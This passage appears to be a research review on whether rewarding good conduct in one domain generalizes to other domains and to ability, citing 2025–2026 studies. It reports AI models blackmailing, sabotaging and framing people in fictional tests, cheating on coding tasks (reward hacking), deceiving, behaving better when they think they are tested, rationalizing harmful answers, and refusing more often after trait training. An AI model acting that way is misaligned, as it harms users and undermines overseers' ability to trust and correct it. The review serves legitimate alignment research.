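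Preference pairs can also yield a useful direction without any training. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) computes this direction from about 100 pairs by subtracting the average activation on rejected answers from the average on chosen ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised GSM8K and HumanEval scores, but these gains were targeted, since the pairs for GSM8K were about math and those for HumanEval were about code. Using pairs from ordinary conversation and testing on math would come much closer to measuring a shared helpfulness direction.

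### Whether misaligned models lose ability

If one direction controlled both conduct and ability, a model that moved far toward bad conduct should also get worse at math. Domingues and colleagues measured both in their eight open models. The table's first three columns use the scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (as bad as possible). Ability is the average change, in points, on GSM8K, a science test and IFEval. All figures are averages over the fine-tuning datasets.

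| Model | Overall misalignment | Deception | Sycophancy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
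| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

In six of the eight models, ability stayed within 1.7 points of its original level. The best comparison is between the two Gemma 3 models, which became misaligned to almost the same degree, yet one lost 5.9 points of ability and the other gained 1.3. Most of the apparent support for a shared direction comes from one model, Ministral. The correlation between misalignment and the change in ability is about −0.66 across all eight models, but about −0.24 without Ministral.

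The different kinds of misbehaviour did not change by the same amount either. Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more sycophantic. The deception figures warrant some caution, because the models already scored as deceptive on 46% to 70% of the items before fine-tuning, and a modest rise from such a high rate looks large on this scale.

Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be weak evidence about its character, since the fine-tuning method left parts of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Many answers became incoherent (the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B), and the team scored behaviour only on the coherent ones.

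*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) covers versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to contradict what the model believed about Brexit or a German cannabis law. Their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not change, but their instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower than those of copies trained on true statements.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of producing a misaligned model. Training on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, while training on answers in the voice of a malicious character left them almost unchanged. The errors in the training answers therefore seem to damage the model's knowledge, and a model can take on a bad character without that damage. Similarly, chosen answers that are more accurate or more carefully worked could raise a math score through their content, whether or not they also make the model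 better behaved.

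## Rewarding good conduct in one domain and testing it in others

If training on wrong answers about car maintenance can make a model behave badly in general, then training on good answers in one subject might make it behave better in general. The repair experiments on GPT-4o could not settle this because they began with a damaged model. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI on an undamaged model in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They rewarded the model for specific good traits during reinforcement learning, then compared it with a baseline on 53 independently built tests of conduct, safety and health advice.

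### Fifteen traits under pressure

The team chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, downside-aware planning (spotting hazards early and preferring reversible steps), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and power-asymmetry awareness (protecting the weaker party). A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering and mathematics.

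In one conversation, a user has 50 minutes before important visitors arrive and wants brighter status lights on warehouse robots. That takes a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are busy. The grading criteria favour the least risky plan that works, such as updating only a few robots that are on their chargers, with clear conditions for stopping. A good answer must also state the remaining risk.

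Unlike a preference pair, these criteria specify the trait being rewarded. The prompt gives the model a reason to abandon that trait, such as a deadline or a user who wants a confident claim.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning mixture. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but was trained only on the standard mixture.

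### Results outside the training data

On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 60.7 out of 100, compared with 40.6 for the baseline. It did better on 44 of the 53 other tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The paper does not name the three tests with significant losses. Its error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

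The team then trained a model using only health conversations for the 5%, and tested it outside health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss (also unnamed). The table shows four of the tests, and higher scores are better on all four.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
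| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Alignment questions | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 (not significant) |

The coding result is a spillover in the strict sense, since none of the added data was about code. It concerns reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Jagadeesh and colleagues write in a summary of the work that the health result initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

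The reverse experiment removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model still improved on health and mental-health tests, including HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the grading criteria.

Both experiments remove subjects from training but keep all the traits. A model that learns from medical questions to admit uncertainty may well admit it in other subjects too, but that is a narrower finding than a general improvement in character. To test for a general improvement, the team could leave truthfulness and related traits out of training and see whether deception still fell.

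### The same conversations with a helpfulness reward

In one control, which comes close to chat-preference training, the team kept the 5% of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of good traits. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests of alignment, health and mental health, while the trait-trained model was significantly better on seven.

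Yin's team also varied prompts and rewards separately and found that the type of reward made little difference to math scores. The type of reward does seem to matter a great deal for conduct, which is direct evidence against a shared helpfulness direction.

This evidence is limited because the baseline had already been through a full run of standard training. That training may have included plenty of reward for helpfulness, so a little more might have had no effect on anything. The same reward could do more for a model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning.

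OpenAI's comparison of its existing models gives only modest support to the idea of one underlying trait. The team ranked 13 models on each of 33 alignment tests, and the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.107. Shuffling the scores at random gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, so the agreement is weak but greater than chance. The average correlation fell to 0.063 after the team controlled for general ability. Some pairs of tests with the same aim agreed closely, but EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, did not.

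### Math, science and code

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested ability, mainly to check that trait training hadn't reduced it. They used math questions from HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, and realistic software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Test | Baseline | Trait training | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (math) | 66.2 | 71.0 | 4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
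| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code) | 23.4 | 30.5 | 7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

Conduct and ability rose together here, as we would expect if they shared a direction. But the math gain could be chance, and even if it is real, it may not be a spillover, because one of the 12 training domains was mathematics and formal reasoning. That domain covered proofs, counterexamples and checking one's assumptions, and if the domains were equally common, it made up about 0.4% of all the training data. Science and engineering were also among the domains.

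The paper reports no ability scores for the health-only model, which would have been a much cleaner test of whether good conduct improves math. It reports none for the helpfulness control either, so the gains can't be attributed to the trait reward.

The code gain is the largest and the least likely to be sampling noise. The model may have improved because cheating less on coding tasks led it to put more work into real solutions, or because its answers changed in length or finished more often, as in NVIDIA's preference stage. Response lengths and counts of unfinished answers would help separate these explanations, but the team reports neither.

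### Refusals and cautious wording

Some of the gains in conduct could come from refusals alone. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. To measure the gains without refusals, the team compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered.

| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait training | Gain when both answered |
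|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | 21.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | 12.6 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | 7.2 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | 1.6 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.2 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 |

On these prompts, the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, and its average gain across all 20 was 11.0 points. Refusals therefore do not explain all of the improvement. But the average gain was 19.9 points on the seven tests that measured traits it had trained on, and only 6.1 points on the other 13.

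Results on a single test also depend heavily on how the team scored it. An appendix measures how often the two models misbehaved on three of these tests. Misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on the anti-scheming test but hardly changed on impossible coding tasks (49.7% and 47.3%). The paper does not explain why these results differ so much from the table above, and the overall pattern is better evidence than any one row.

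Graders may also simply favor cautious wording. In one of the paper's examples, a user whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definite diagnosis rather than a list of possibilities. The baseline's answer is hay fever. The trait-trained model gives the same answer but adds that it cannot diagnose the user for certain online. A grader that favors caution would rate the second answer higher, though many users would not.

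Cautious wording can't account for all the results. The trait-trained model also did better on a test of unnecessary clarifying questions, where too much caution should lower the score. Cautious wording also would not help on GPQA-Diamond or HMMT, which have fixed answers.

In *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a small experiment from a Harvard course, a student fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,000 bioethics answers and tested it on questions about environmental policy. Its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4. But GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and graded the test, so the model could have gained by picking up GPT-4o's style. The score also rose when the student trained the model on the model's own answers to ordinary prompts, apparently because it kept more closely to the question. The alignment score therefore seems to include general answer quality.

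### Overlap with the tests and recognition of test prompts

The training criteria and the tests partly measure the same things. Across OpenAI's existing models, scores on the trait test correlated at 0.85 with scores on the company's factuality test and at 0.84 with scores on DeceptionBench, a public test of deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that some tests may depend on the same tendencies as the trained traits. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits govern much of a model's conduct.

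A model might also behave well only when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which introduced one of the tests OpenAI used, reports that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real.

OpenAI's best check on this uses 16 tests built from real user traffic. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The gain on real traffic could be smaller because the model partly responds to prompts that look like tests. It could equally be smaller because models rarely misbehave in ordinary conversations, which leaves less room for improvement.

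### Similar results from other groups

Anthropic found a comparable transfer from chat to tool use a month earlier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. They think its earlier safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat-based RLHF, left a gap when the model had tools and goals of its own.

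They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The team thinks the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations, which is a reason to doubt that training on general preferences would teach that behaviour.

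Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such answers, it fell to about 1%. The team then tried chats in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as the 85 million, even though the model used no tools in them. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. So chat data can improve conduct in a very different setting, but the quality of the answers matters a great deal.

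*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a much weaker model, a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe answers about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the worst of the eight resulting models gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often. The models also became safer on topics that the researchers had filtered out of the data.

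That is a shorter jump than OpenAI's from health to code, because declining one kind of harmful request is much like declining another. The test also doesn't penalize needless refusals. A second result is harder to attribute to refusals. The researchers wrote the safe answers according to different ethical theories. Models trained on consequentialist answers later agreed more with utilitarian statements, while those trained on duty-based answers agreed more with statements about moral rules.

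Good conduct does not always transfer so well. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, to follow a short constitution with rules such as being honest and avoiding harm. They used documents about the rules, then example answers, then reinforcement learning with a judge. The model cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, but by the end it lied about as often as before on a standard honesty test, and two of its three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often in Anthropic's scenarios. Its science and instruction-following scores ended close to where they started, showing no clear gain in ability.

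### Resistance to later harmful training

OpenAI also tested whether a prompt could undo the good conduct. When the models were told to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell by 25.1 points, and the trait-trained model's fell by 11.9. A prompt asking for careful medical advice raised both scores by about 9 points, so the trait-trained model still responded to instructions.

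The team then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which usually causes emergent misalignment. This time they compared the trait-trained model with one that had received none of the reinforcement learning.

| Test | Points lost without RL | Points lost after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Alignment questions | 46 | 7 |
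| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 27 | 16 |

By the first measure, the trait-trained model learned to give bad health advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model, but its other behaviour worsened much less. The team acknowledges that this comparison cannot show that the traits were responsible, because a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Fine-tuning the original baseline on the same bad advice would show whether it does.

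Harmful rewards may be harder to resist than harmful examples. Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded their models for answering dangerous requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. Models trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed just as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

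The constitution did change how the models reasoned. They argued that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". In a second experiment, the models trained on a constitution also learned to cheat on coding tasks when the reward allowed it, but they cheated less than the original model on the text-based tasks in School of Reward Hacks.

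Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a similar weakness in alignment training done between pretraining and fine-tuning. This training helped when later data was consistent with it, but small amounts of conflicting data were enough to undermine it.
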